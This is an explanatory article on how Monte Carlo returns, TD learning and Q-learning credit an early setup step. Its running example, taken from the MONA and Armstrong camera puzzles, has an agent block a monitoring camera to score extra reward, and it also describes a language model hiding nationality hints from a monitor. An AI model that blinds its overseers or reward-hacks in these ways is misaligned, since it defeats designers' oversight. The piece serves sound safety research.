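# How Monte Carlo returns, temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces credit early actions that set up a later exploit

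## What does it take for training to reward an early step that only pays off later?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Rewards often arrive long after the actions responsible for them, so the training algorithm needs a way to decide which earlier actions to encourage. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. The literature mostly treats it as an obstacle to useful behaviour, because an agent that cannot connect a late win to an early move plays badly. But an agent can also collect a late reward that its designers never meant to give, and the method of assigning credit then determines whether it learns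 the early move that made that reward possible.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method of that name, includes a small grid puzzle with this structure. An agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, with at most 50 steps in an episode (one complete run of the task). The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera looks along the bottom row, and the episode ends as soon as a box drops into the hole in the camera's view. But the boxes are opaque, so the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unobserved, and then push in the first as well, for two points instead of one. The paper also defines a reward that captures what the designers intended, which is 1 for the first box and minus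 1 for each further box. The two-box plan earns zero under that reward, before step penalties.

The puzzle is based on Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), which has six boxes and a second program that switches the robot off once the camera detects a box in the hole. Armstrong pointed out that a robot with no model of the camera or what it triggers can still find the plan by trial and error.

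Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer would object to. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that total. A step here ends with a reward or with a response from the environment that the agent could react to. In the grid puzzle, blocking the camera is the setup and scoring the extra box is the exploit. Blocking the camera alone earns nothing, and pushing in a box while the camera is clear earns one point and ends the episode.

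The exploit is easier to learn than the setup. Once a box covers the camera, each push into the hole earns a point, and almost any algorithm will strengthen an action that is rewarded right away. The moves that block the camera earn minus 0.01 each, the same as wandering about. Their value depends on whether the agent then pushes boxes into the hole, which an untrained agent seldom does.

In two informal programs built on Armstrong's puzzle, the setup for the exploit appears later than the intended plan. For *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, Armstrong computed the value of every move in a simplified grid by repeated sweeps, each of which extends the robot's foresight by roughly one step. The intended one-box plan appeared at a depth of 6 and the camera-blocking plan at 17. In *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a browser demo with a neural-network learner, the agent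 seemed to learn to push a box into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to put a block in the camera's row beforehand by 30,000, though according to the page it is hard to tell what the network has learned. Some of this delay arises because the exploit takes more moves than the intended plan. Measuring the part due to credit assignment requires a task in which both plans are the same length.

### The running example

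This task keeps the camera but removes the grid. An episode has ten steps, and a reward counts the same whenever it comes. At step 1 the agent either prepares, which covers the camera and gives a reward of −0.1, or skips. Steps 2 to 9 each give +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, whatever the agent does. At step 10 the agent either tries the exploit or finishes normally. The exploit gives a reward of 2 if the agent prepared. Every other ending gives 1, including trying the exploit with the camera uncovered.

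Before training, the agent prepares 10% of the time and independently tries the exploit 20% of the time, so the complete hack occurs in 2% of episodes. The hack fits the definition above because, leaving aside the random rewards, the agent gets 0.9 if it prepares and then finishes normally, 1 if it tries the exploit unprepared, and 1.9 if it prepares and then tries the exploit.

Researchers have long used tasks like this to test credit assignment. In the "umbrella" problem from Osband and colleagues' *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), only the first decision matters, and a long chain of distractions follows it. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL* (2023) describes a version of this chain that can run to 100 steps and includes random rewards that do not depend on the agent's actions. *RUDDER* (2018) compares learning methods on a task where only the first action determines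 the reward at the end. The camera example is more complicated than the umbrella problem because its payoff depends on both the first action and a choice at step 10, and training is changing that later choice at the same time.

### What preparing is really worth

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each available action a probability in each state. The state is the information about the present situation that is available to the policy. In the running example, the state records the step number and whether the camera is covered, except in variants that hide the camera. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The running example has no discounting, so γ is 1.

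The value of a state is the average return from that state under a particular policy. The value of an action is the same average when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy from then on. For preparing, under the starting policy, the sum is short. The cost is 0.1, the eight random rewards average zero, and the last step pays 2 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8:

$$Q(\text{prepare}) = -0.1 + 0 + (0.2 \times 2) + (0.8 \times 1) = 1.1$$

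Skipping always leads to an ending with a reward of 1, so its value is 1.0. If the agent tries the exploit with probability *p*, preparing has a value of 0.9 + *p*.

| How often the agent tries the exploit | Value of preparing | Value of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% (starting policy) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Always | 1.9 | 1.0 |

If the agent follows preparation with the exploit less than 10% of the time, preparing lowers its expected return, and an algorithm with perfect credit assignment would train the setup away. Above 10%, preparing raises the expected return slightly, and the gain grows as the agent uses the exploit more often. Learning the exploit also depends on preparing. With the camera uncovered, both choices at step 10 give a reward of 1, so an agent that never prepares has no reason to favour the exploit. The setup and the exploit can therefore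 each make the other more common, or both can disappear before either is established.

An action's advantage is its value minus the state's value, or how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. The starting state's value is (0.1 × 1.1) + (0.9 × 1.0) = 1.01, so preparing has an advantage of 0.09 and skipping has an advantage of −0.01. At step 10, with the camera covered, the state's value is 1.2 and the exploit's is 2, so the exploit's advantage is 0.8, about nine times that of the setup that made it possible.

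Credit here means how much training raises or lowers an action's probability because of later reward. Pignatelli and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measure of an action's influence on an outcome, such as the advantage. The two senses are linked in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, because the average change in an action's probability grows with its advantage. An ideal learner would therefore slightly raise the probability of preparing from the first day.

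### Two targets

A real learner doesn't know the true values, so it has to estimate them from episodes. Two basic methods do this by moving the current estimate *V* of a state's value a fraction of the way towards a target, the number they treat as the right answer for that state. The methods differ in what they use as the target.

| | Monte Carlo (MC) | One-step temporal difference (TD) |
|---|---|---|
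| Target for the state at step *t* | $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ | $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ |
| What it uses | Every reward that actually followed, up to the end of the episode. | The next reward, plus the current estimate for the state after it. |
| Target at step 1 after one complete hack, if all estimates start at zero | 1.9 plus the eight random rewards | −0.1 |

Cichosz, in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, gives the example of forecasting Sunday's weather on each day of the week. The traditional approach corrects every forecast on Sunday, using the actual weather. The temporal-difference approach corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday by moving it closer to Tuesday's forecast. This allows learning before Sunday, but Monday's forecast can only become as good as Tuesday's.

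A critic is a learned estimate of value, and bootstrapping means using its estimate for a later state in place of the rewards that actually followed. The TD error is the gap between the TD target and the current estimate, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a critic together, commonly use the TD error as a stand-in for the advantage. This works well in the running example if the critic is accurate. The state just after preparing is worth 1.2 and the starting state 1.01, so the TD error for preparing is −0.1 + 1.2 − 1.01 = 0.09, which equals the advantage and includes none of the random rewards. But if the critic has not yet learned that a covered camera matters and values every state at 1.0, the TD error is −0.1, and training pushes the agent away from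 the setup, even after an episode in which the hack succeeded. Whether training rewards the setup in this kind of learner therefore depends almost entirely on whether the critic learns to value the covered camera 0.2 above the uncovered one.

Both methods can learn on-policy or off-policy. On-policy learning evaluates or improves the same policy that produced the data. Off-policy learning uses data from a different policy, such as an older version of the agent or, as Gammelli and colleagues mention, a human demonstrator. The value of preparing depends on the policy that follows it. If a log of episodes comes from an agent that tried the exploit 5% of the time, the average return after preparing will be close to 0.95. If the agent now in training always exploits, its true return after preparing is 1.9, so a learner that uses the log's average will discourage a move that would have nearly doubled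 the agent's return.

### Four measures for comparing methods

Bias is the gap between a method's average estimate and the true value. A Monte Carlo return has no bias because the true value is defined as its average. The one-step target includes the critic's error at the next state, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this error shrinks as the critic improves. Both the size and the direction of the bias matter for a setup step, because a critic that undervalues the state where the camera is covered by more than about 0.1 can turn the credit for preparing from positive to negative.

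The one-step target has lower variance than the full return, meaning that its estimates scatter less from one episode to the next. The one-step target contains one reward and one transition, while the full return at step 1 contains all eight random rewards, which together can add or subtract as much as 4. After preparing, a single return has a standard deviation of about 1.47, but the difference between preparing and skipping that the learner has to detect is 0.1. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the general difficulty as telling lucky outcomes apart from those caused by informed decisions, and in this task many episodes that skip preparation still have high returns by luck.

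Speed is measured by the number of episodes before the probability of preparing clearly rises. High variance slows learning, but a method with very steady estimates can also be slow if credit for the exploit takes many episodes to reach step 1. Speed is especially important when the setup is rare at first. The agent initially prepares in one episode out of ten, and if early mistakes lower that rate, it has fewer episodes with a covered camera to learn from.

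Generalisation is whether what an agent learns in the states it has visited carries over to states it has not. A critic can generalise if it computes values from features of the state, as a neural network does, but not if it stores a separate number for each state. Gammelli and colleagues list generalisation among the main advantages of feature-based critics, because the agent no longer has to try every action in every state. But it can also spread an unintended exploit. An agent that has learned the value of a covered camera in one room may cover the camera in the next, where doing so has never earned it any reward.

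## How does a full-return policy gradient credit the early step?

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy-gradient method for learning from full returns. The agent plays an episode to the end, and the algorithm then makes each action it took more or less likely, depending on the return that followed. In the running example, a complete hack has a return of 1.9 plus the eight random rewards, and REINFORCE uses that whole sum to update the choice at step 1. The setup therefore gets credit for the exploit the first time the two occur together. But it also gets credit for the random rewards, which at the start of training are much larger than the benefit of preparing.

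### Where the update comes from

Let θ (theta) stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, and let τ (tau) be a complete episode with total reward *R*(τ). The expected total reward is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Training moves θ along the gradient of *J*, the direction in which *J* rises fastest. Changing θ changes how likely each episode is, but not what it pays. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

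$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, so the agent can estimate it from the episodes it plays. An episode's probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the others have a gradient of zero:

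$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\Big]$$

The environment's dynamics no longer appear in the formula. REINFORCE can credit step 1 without a model of how a covered camera leads to a reward at step 10 or an estimate of the value of any state in between. If the agent could not see the camera during steps 2 to 9, the update at step 1 would be the same.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues tested this with a short task in which the first action determines the final reward but the states in between all look alike. A learner that bootstrapped from those states could not learn good values, even when the rewards contained no noise. Using full returns avoided this problem, but performance fell when the researchers added random rewards along the way. All results were averaged over 100 runs.

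Two changes make the estimate less noisy without altering its average. Both use the fact that the probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Multiplying this by any number that is already settled when the agent chooses still gives zero. The rewards from before step *t* are settled by then, so they can go, which leaves the return from step *t* onwards (the "reward-to-go", $G_t$). For the same reason, the algorithm can subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, a number that depends only on the state:

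$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The baseline is usually a learned prediction of the return, although in language-model training it is often the average score of several answers to the same prompt. A bad prediction makes the updates noisier but does not change their average. Bootstrapping from a learned value is much riskier, because the same mistake about a covered camera could make the setup's credit negative.

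The guarantee can fail if the baseline also depends on the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a baseline computed from the action and the return, and proved it unbiased assuming that any action could have led to any return that occurs. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the resulting method is biased in many relevant environments. The running example is one of them, because the return reveals which action was taken. Returns after preparing always end in .9, or in .1 if negative, while returns after skipping are whole numbers. With this baseline, the average push towards preparing would be about nine times too strong.

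### A small signal in a noisy return

Suppose a single parameter, the preparing logit, sets the probability of preparing through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. When that probability is 0.1, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.9 for preparing and −0.1 for skipping. Preparing has a value of 1.1 and skipping has a value of 1.0, so the average update, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

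$$(0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1.1) - (0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1.0) = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$$

The average update is positive, as it should be. But with a perfect baseline of 1.01, the update from a single episode has a standard deviation of 0.44, almost 50 times that average. In 36% of episodes, the eight random rewards add up to −1 or less. Even a complete hack then has a return below the baseline, so the update makes preparing less likely.

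The baseline reduces the variance of the update from 0.30 to 0.19. It cannot remove the rest, because almost all of that comes from events after step 1, which can't be predicted from the state at step 1. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two sources of this kind of noise, external factors and the agent's own later actions. Here the random rewards contribute 2.0 to the variance of the return after preparing, and the agent's inconsistent use of the exploit contributes 0.16.

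How many episodes would it take to tell that preparing is better? A common rough test asks for a difference of at least two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts the measured difference. For every *n* episodes in which the agent prepares, there are 9*n* in which it skips, so the test requires

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2.16}{n} + \frac{2.0}{9n}} = 0.1$$

This gives *n* ≈ 950, or about 9,500 episodes in all. The table shows the same calculation for two other cases in which the agent also prepares 10% of the time.

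| Case | Advantage of preparing over skipping | Variance after preparing | Variance after skipping | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1 | 2.16 | 2.0 | about 9,500 |
| Starting policy, no random rewards | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | about 640 |
| Exploit always follows preparing | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | about 110 |

A real learner updates its policy continually instead of waiting for 9,500 episodes, and over a much shorter run the sum of its updates is mostly luck. The delay itself doesn't affect how many episodes the agent needs. If the eight middle steps gave no reward, the agent would need the same 640 episodes whether there were eight of them or eight hundred.

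### The exploit comes first

The last row of the table shows how much the setup's credit depends on what the agent does at step 10. If the agent prepares with probability *a* and tries the exploit with probability *e* once the camera is covered, the average push on the preparing logit is *a*(1 − *a*)(*e* − 0.1). This is negative when *e* is below 10%, the exploit rate at which preparing breaks even. On-policy training therefore correctly discourages the setup in an agent that rarely follows it up, even if the setup would earn a high return for an agent that did so more often.

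When the agent chooses whether to try the exploit at step 10, only one reward remains, so the return contains none of the noise from earlier steps. With the camera covered and a baseline of 1.2, trying the exploit earns 0.8 more than expected, so the update makes it more likely. Finishing normally earns 0.2 less than expected, so the update makes that choice less likely, which also makes the exploit more likely. Every episode with a covered camera therefore favors the exploit. Averaged over all episodes, the push toward the exploit is 0.016, less than twice the 0.009 push toward the setup, but it is far more reliable.

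If training followed these averages exactly from the starting policy, with small steps of equal size and a separate parameter for each choice, the exploit rate would reach 50% when the preparing rate had reached only 27%. By the time the agent prepared in half of all episodes, it would follow up with the exploit 68% of the time.

If the exploit rate starts at 5% instead of 20%, the preparing rate first falls from 10% to about 7.5%, then recovers once the exploit rate passes 10%. If the exploit rate starts at 1%, the preparing rate falls to about one episode in 9,000 before the exploit becomes common enough to make preparing worthwhile, so in practice the hack would probably never appear.

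Longer setups make this worse. Suppose that covering the camera took three actions, each with a probability of 10%, and that the first reduced the reward by 0.1. The exploit would then follow the first action only 0.2% of the time, far below the 10% needed to offset that loss. Two theoretical papers on language-model training reach a similar conclusion about long tasks in general. *h1* (2025) models success as a chain of steps that must all be correct, and shows that the training signal vanishes on long chains because so few attempts earn any reward. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that REINFORCE-style algorithms learn short combinations of steps, but that beyond a critical length the gradient is exponentially flat for a policy that starts close to random. It also describes how training on tasks that range smoothly from short to long avoids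 this problem, because the easier tasks keep providing a signal until the next ones become learnable. By the same reasoning, a long hack should be much easier to find if shorter versions of it already earn some reward.

A loan task from Farquhar and colleagues provides some experimental evidence about the order of learning. A language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to accept it from the rewritten text alone. Decisions that use nationality earn more reward, but a monitor penalises any mention of it, so the hack is to hint at nationality in the rewrite and act on the hint. The researchers substituted a frozen model for the decision step to check how much the hack relied on the two steps adapting to each other. Ordinary reinforcement learning first found a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, and later a better one that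 relied on it. This fits the pattern only loosely, since the task has just two steps and the early hack was not simply the second half of the later one.

The asymmetry also affects how an agent unlearns a hack. Meulemans and colleagues note that an agent that must fetch a key and later open a door for a reward has to learn both actions, but can stop collecting the reward just by leaving the door shut. Suppose the designers of the running example changed the exploit's reward to 1, like every other ending, when the agent was already preparing 90% of the time. Covering the camera would then only lower the return by 0.1. But with the same random rewards, the average push against it would be only 0.009, and the two-standard-error test would take about 8,900 episodes, so the agent could keep covering the camera long after there was any reason to.

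### How the noise shows up in experiments

A full return credits every action that came before the reward, including those that had nothing to do with it. Suppose the agent also presses one of two buttons that do nothing at step 5. After a lucky episode, the update makes the agent more likely to press the same button again. The error cancels over many episodes because neither button does better on average. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) describe this as treating correlation as causation. They warn that policy gradients converge in the limit but may take a long time to do so.

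Researchers measure the problem with tasks such as the umbrella problem, for which *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* allows 1,000 episodes. The key-to-door task is closer to the running example because its final reward depends on both an early and a late action. In the version from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), the agent can pick up a key in the first room, spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points in the second, and, if it has the key, can open a door in the third to get a further reward.

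Hung and colleagues also derived an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for the early action's update, defined as the squared length of the average update divided by its variance:

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(\text{apple rewards}) \times C + \text{Var}(\Delta\theta \text{ without apples})}$$

Here Δθ is the update from one episode, and *C* does not depend on the rewards. Averaging over *S* independent episodes multiplies the ratio by *S*. In the running example the ratio is about 0.0004 for one episode, so 9,500 episodes bring it to about 4, the same threshold as in the two-standard-error test. As the formula predicts, agents in the experiments with an ordinary recurrent network and no discounting learned to fetch the key when the total reward from the apples varied little, and did steadily worse as the researchers increased that variation.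 *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), which uses a similar task with a 60-step middle phase, also identifies unrelated rewards as a greater challenge than the delay.

Meulemans and colleagues reduced the task to a one-dimensional track so that they could calculate the exact gradient. On a track of length *L*, each apple gives a reward of 2/*L* or 18/*L* at random, and the treasure behind the door gives 4/*L*. When *L* is 100, the treasure's reward is 0.04, while the total reward from the apples has a standard deviation of about 0.8 if the agent collects them all. REINFORCE did not learn to pick up the key consistently in the episodes allowed, but a policy gradient given perfect action values solved the task almost immediately. Since both methods had to learn the same behaviour, the difference came from the noise in the returns.

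More recently, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) used a 50-step umbrella task in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*. The correct first action depends on a signal with two possible values, and the final reward is 0.02 if the agent chose correctly and −0.02 if it did not. Every earlier step gives a reward of −0.08 or 0.12 at random. By the two-standard-error test, an agent that starts out choosing evenly would need about 9,800 episodes to identify the right action for both signals. The researchers ran each method ten times, for 10,000 episodes each time. Their method trains a second model to guess the agent's action from a later reward, and doesn't count that reward towards the action's credit if it gives no clue to which action the agent took. It learned faster than three versions of a standard actor-critic, including one that used full returns with a learned baseline.

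The same paper shows that REINFORCE can be this noisy even without a delay. In a task with a single choice, the two actions had average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. Over 1,000 samples, the variance of the updates was 5.99 for REINFORCE and 0.11 for the new method with a perfect guessing model. The average updates, 0.20 for REINFORCE and 0.24 for the new method, were both close to the true gradient of 0.25.

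Ramesh and colleagues then varied delay and noise separately, in a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit but the paddle locks after a set number of steps. For comparison, they used an actor-critic that blends full returns with a critic's estimates. When the paddle locked after 4 of the 39 steps and each intermediate step gave a random reward of 1.5 or −1.5, the actor-critic failed almost completely. With random rewards a third of that size, it was the best method at nearly every locking time.

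## How does temporal-difference learning pass the exploit's value back, and how fast?

One-step TD learning keeps most of this noise out of the setup's update by using the critic's estimate for the next state in place of the rewards that follow. But that estimate helps only once it reflects the exploit's reward, which comes nine steps later. Until then, preparing appears only to reduce reward.

### One state per episode

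This example uses a critic that stores a separate value estimate for each state. Every estimate starts at 1.0, the reward for an ordinary ending. Each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, so the learning rate, α (alpha), is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out the random rewards, and the agent carries out the complete hack in every episode.

At step 10 of the first episode the target is 2, so the estimate for a covered camera at step 10 rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The estimates for the earlier covered states don't change, because when the agent passed through step 9, the target was the estimate for step 10, which was still 1.0. In the second episode that target is 1.1, so the estimate for step 9 rises to 1.01. The estimate for step 8 doesn't rise until the third episode.

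| After episode | Step 10 | Step 9 | Step 8 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.271 | 1.028 | 1.001 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.344 | 1.052 | 1.004 | 1.0001 |

The estimated value of the state just after preparing first changes in the ninth episode, by one billionth. Until then, the TD error for preparing is negative, even though every episode ends with the exploit.

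The general formula is short. Let $c_d(k)$ be the share of its gap that an estimate has closed after *k* visits, where *d* counts the updates between it and the reward. The covered state at step 10 has *d* = 1, and the action of preparing has *d* = 10. Each visit mixes the old estimate with the old estimate one step closer to the reward:

$$c_d(k+1) = (1-\alpha)\,c_d(k) + \alpha\,c_{d-1}(k), \qquad c_0 = 1$$

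Coin tosses follow the same rule. If a coin lands heads with probability α, then the chance of at least *d* heads in *k* + 1 tosses is (1 − α) times the chance of *d* heads in the first *k*, plus α times the chance of *d* − 1. So

$$c_d(k) = P\big(\text{Binomial}(k, \alpha) \ge d\big)$$

With temporal-difference learning, an estimate *d* steps from the exploit's reward needs slightly fewer than *d*/α visits to close half the gap to its final value, where α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, that takes 7 visits if *d* is 1, 47 if *d* is 5, 97 if *d* is 10 and about 1,000 if *d* is 100. A learner that uses full returns with the same learning rate needs 7 visits at any distance.

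In the running example, the exploit follows preparing only 20% of the time under the starting policy, so a covered camera is worth 1.2, which is 0.2 above the critic's initial estimate. Preparing reduces the reward by 0.1, so its average TD error stays negative until the critic has closed half of that gap for the state just after it. This takes 87 visits, or about 870 episodes, since the agent prepares in one episode out of ten. At the beginning of this period, the average push on the preparing logit is −0.009, which is the same size as the correct push but in the wrong direction. If the policy learns quickly compared with the critic, the agent may almost stop preparing before the exploit's value is passed back.

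In a plain chain like this one, TD's lower noise doesn't make up for its delay. With the random rewards back in and α at 0.1, the full-return estimate of preparing's value ends up scattering around the truth with a standard deviation of about 0.34, against 0.18 for one-step TD. Lowering the full-return learner's α to 0.03 brings its scatter down to 0.18 as well, and it still closes half the gap in 23 visits, compared with 97 for TD. TD has more to gain when many routes lead into the same states, because it can combine what it learns about them from different episodes.

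### What the agent does next, or the best it could do

The walk-through used the value of the agent's current behaviour. SARSA, an algorithm named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, learns action values in this way. Its target contains the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action available instead:

$$\text{SARSA: } r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \qquad\quad \text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

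*Highway Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Strupl and colleagues, 2024) states that repeated Bellman expectation updates converge to the value of a given policy, while repeated Bellman optimality updates converge to the best value any policy could achieve.

At the starting exploit rate, the value of preparing settles at 1.1 under SARSA and 1.9 under Q-learning. Once Q-learning has learned that the exploit yields a reward of 2 when the camera is covered, it values the covered state at 2, however rarely the agent uses the exploit. If the exploit rate were 5%, SARSA would value preparing at 0.95 and discourage it, while Q-learning would still arrive at 1.9. The full-return policy gradient, like SARSA, can discourage preparing when the agent seldom follows through. Q-learning avoids this problem, provided that exploration keeps producing an occasional complete hack.

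Q-learning also learns from episodes in which the agent prepares and then finishes normally, because the update at step 9 uses the exploit's estimated value whether or not the agent collects it. This doesn't save much time at first. From the same starting estimates, preparing overtakes skipping after roughly 80 episodes with a covered camera, compared with 97 for SARSA. The larger effect is on the final preference for preparing, which is 0.9 instead of 0.1.

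The contrast is sharpest when the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the learned values, as when it learns from a log of old episodes. A SARSA agent that usually picks its highest-valued action will soon exploit most of the time when the camera is covered, and its value for preparing will then rise too. If it explores by choosing at random on 20% of steps, it exploits 90% of the time and values preparing at 1.8. Many actor-critic methods train the critic to estimate the current policy's value, so their critics behave like SARSA here.

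### Replay and the order of updates

The formula counts updates, and an update doesn't have to use new experience. Many Q-learning systems store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. A single stored episode containing the exploit could supply all the updates needed to carry the exploit's value back to step 1, although replaying it adds no evidence about how often the exploit works.

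Replay usually draws transitions at random, which wastes many early updates. Lee, Choi and Chung (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, show this in a chain of four states with one reward at the end. If the first state is updated before the last, it copies a value of zero. Random sampling needs more than 40 updates to be nearly certain of learning the right path, while a single backward pass through the stored episode needs 5. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) also trains on stored transitions in reverse order.

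Backward order helps less than this suggests if the learning rate stays small. In the running example, preparing would reach its halfway point after 88 visits instead of 97, because each backward step still passes on only a tenth of the change. Lee and colleagues avoid this decay by setting the learning rate to 1 within the episode. After a complete hack, one such pass gives preparing the full 1.9 plus all eight random rewards, so it recreates the Monte Carlo return, including its noise.

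Lee and colleagues also found that backward updates overestimate values when used with neural networks. The maximum in Q-learning tends to select estimates that are too high, and repeated backward steps compound the error. Their deep version therefore blends each backed-up value with the existing estimate. Across 49 Atari games, it matched the mean score of the standard deep Q-network (DQN) with 5% of the samples and its median score with 10%.

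Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, tested the effect of update order alone by taking an existing Q-learning algorithm that updates each episode from start to finish and reversing the order. They scored performance on a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for perfect play. In a 20-state chain with the large reward at the far end, the score rose from 22 to 44. In a five-step combination lock, it rose from 10 to 22, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

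### Bias from the starting estimates

Bootstrapping carries two kinds of bias, and only one of them fades with practice. The bias that fades comes from the critic's starting values. *RUDDER* analyses it by treating a value estimate as a running average. If the true average is μ and the estimate starts at μ₀, the bias after *n* updates on unbiased samples is

$$(1-\alpha)^n(\mu_0 - \mu)$$

The bias in a state's value estimate shrinks quickly when its samples are unbiased, but in a bootstrapped chain only the last state has unbiased samples from the start. *RUDDER* proves that with a single delayed reward and estimates that start at zero, the first correction to reach an early action is multiplied by the learning rate α for every step of delay. The paper concludes that the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

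For a fixed chain, that conclusion is too strong. The first correction is tiny, but later ones are much larger, and by the coin-toss formula the number of visits grows only in proportion to the distance. *RUDDER* notes that the exponential result doesn't cover an agent that always travels the same sequence of states with a fixed learning rate. The result is meant for agents that wander through many different sequences. Exponential growth also appears in a simple chain if the learner averages all its targets equally, so that α is 1/*n* at the *n*th visit, because the early, uninformative targets always count as much as later ones. Under this rule, closing half the gap for preparing takes about 8,700 visits, and each additional step of delay multiplies that number by about 2.7.

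*RUDDER* contrasts this bias with the variance of full returns, which obeys its own recursion. Without discounting,

$$\text{Var}(G_t) = \text{Var}(r_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(G_{t+1})\big] + \text{Var}\big(Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big)$$

where every term depends on the present state and action. For preparing, this adds up to the 2.16 behind the slow learning of the full-return method. TD replaces the later rewards with a fixed estimate, so the middle term disappears. When states branch, the number of estimates that a noisy late reward disturbs can grow exponentially with the delay.

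Two of *RUDDER*'s experiments have an early step that loses reward at first, like the one in the running example. In a grid world, an agent can walk to a bomb and try to defuse it. The attempt succeeds half the time, and success earns 1,000 points at the end of the episode. Each step towards the bomb loses a little reward, and each step away gains some. In the other task, Trace-Back, moving up and then right loses 50 points at once and earns 150 at step 20, while any other opening earns 50. In both tasks, a form of Q-learning with eligibility traces needed a number of episodes that appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. *RUDDER*'s method was much faster. It trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence so far, and gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction.

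Wang and colleagues later tested a different remedy on Trace-Back and another of *RUDDER*'s tasks. Their algorithm computes both a one-step target and one that follows the recorded rewards much further, then uses the larger. It solved the two tasks in about 100 and 20 episodes, compared with more than 1,000 and 2,000 for *RUDDER*, and longer delays made no visible difference. So a value-based learner can credit a distant setup quickly, and the slowness comes from passing value back one state at a time.

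### When the state hides the setup

The other bias doesn't fade. Suppose the state records the step number but not whether the camera is covered. The critic then has a single estimate for each of steps 2 to 10, which averages over episodes with and without preparation. Under the starting policy, 2% of episodes end with a reward of 2 and the rest with 1, so these merged states are worth 1.02. The one-step targets at step 1 become

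$$\text{prepare: } -0.1 + 1.02 = 0.92 \qquad\quad \text{skip: } 0 + 1.02 = 1.02$$

The true values are 1.1 and 1.0, so TD reverses the order. More training doesn't fix this, because it only settles the critic's estimate more firmly at 1.02. A higher exploit rate doesn't help either, since it raises both targets equally and the target for preparing stays 0.1 lower. Full returns still give the right order because they don't use an estimate for the merged states.

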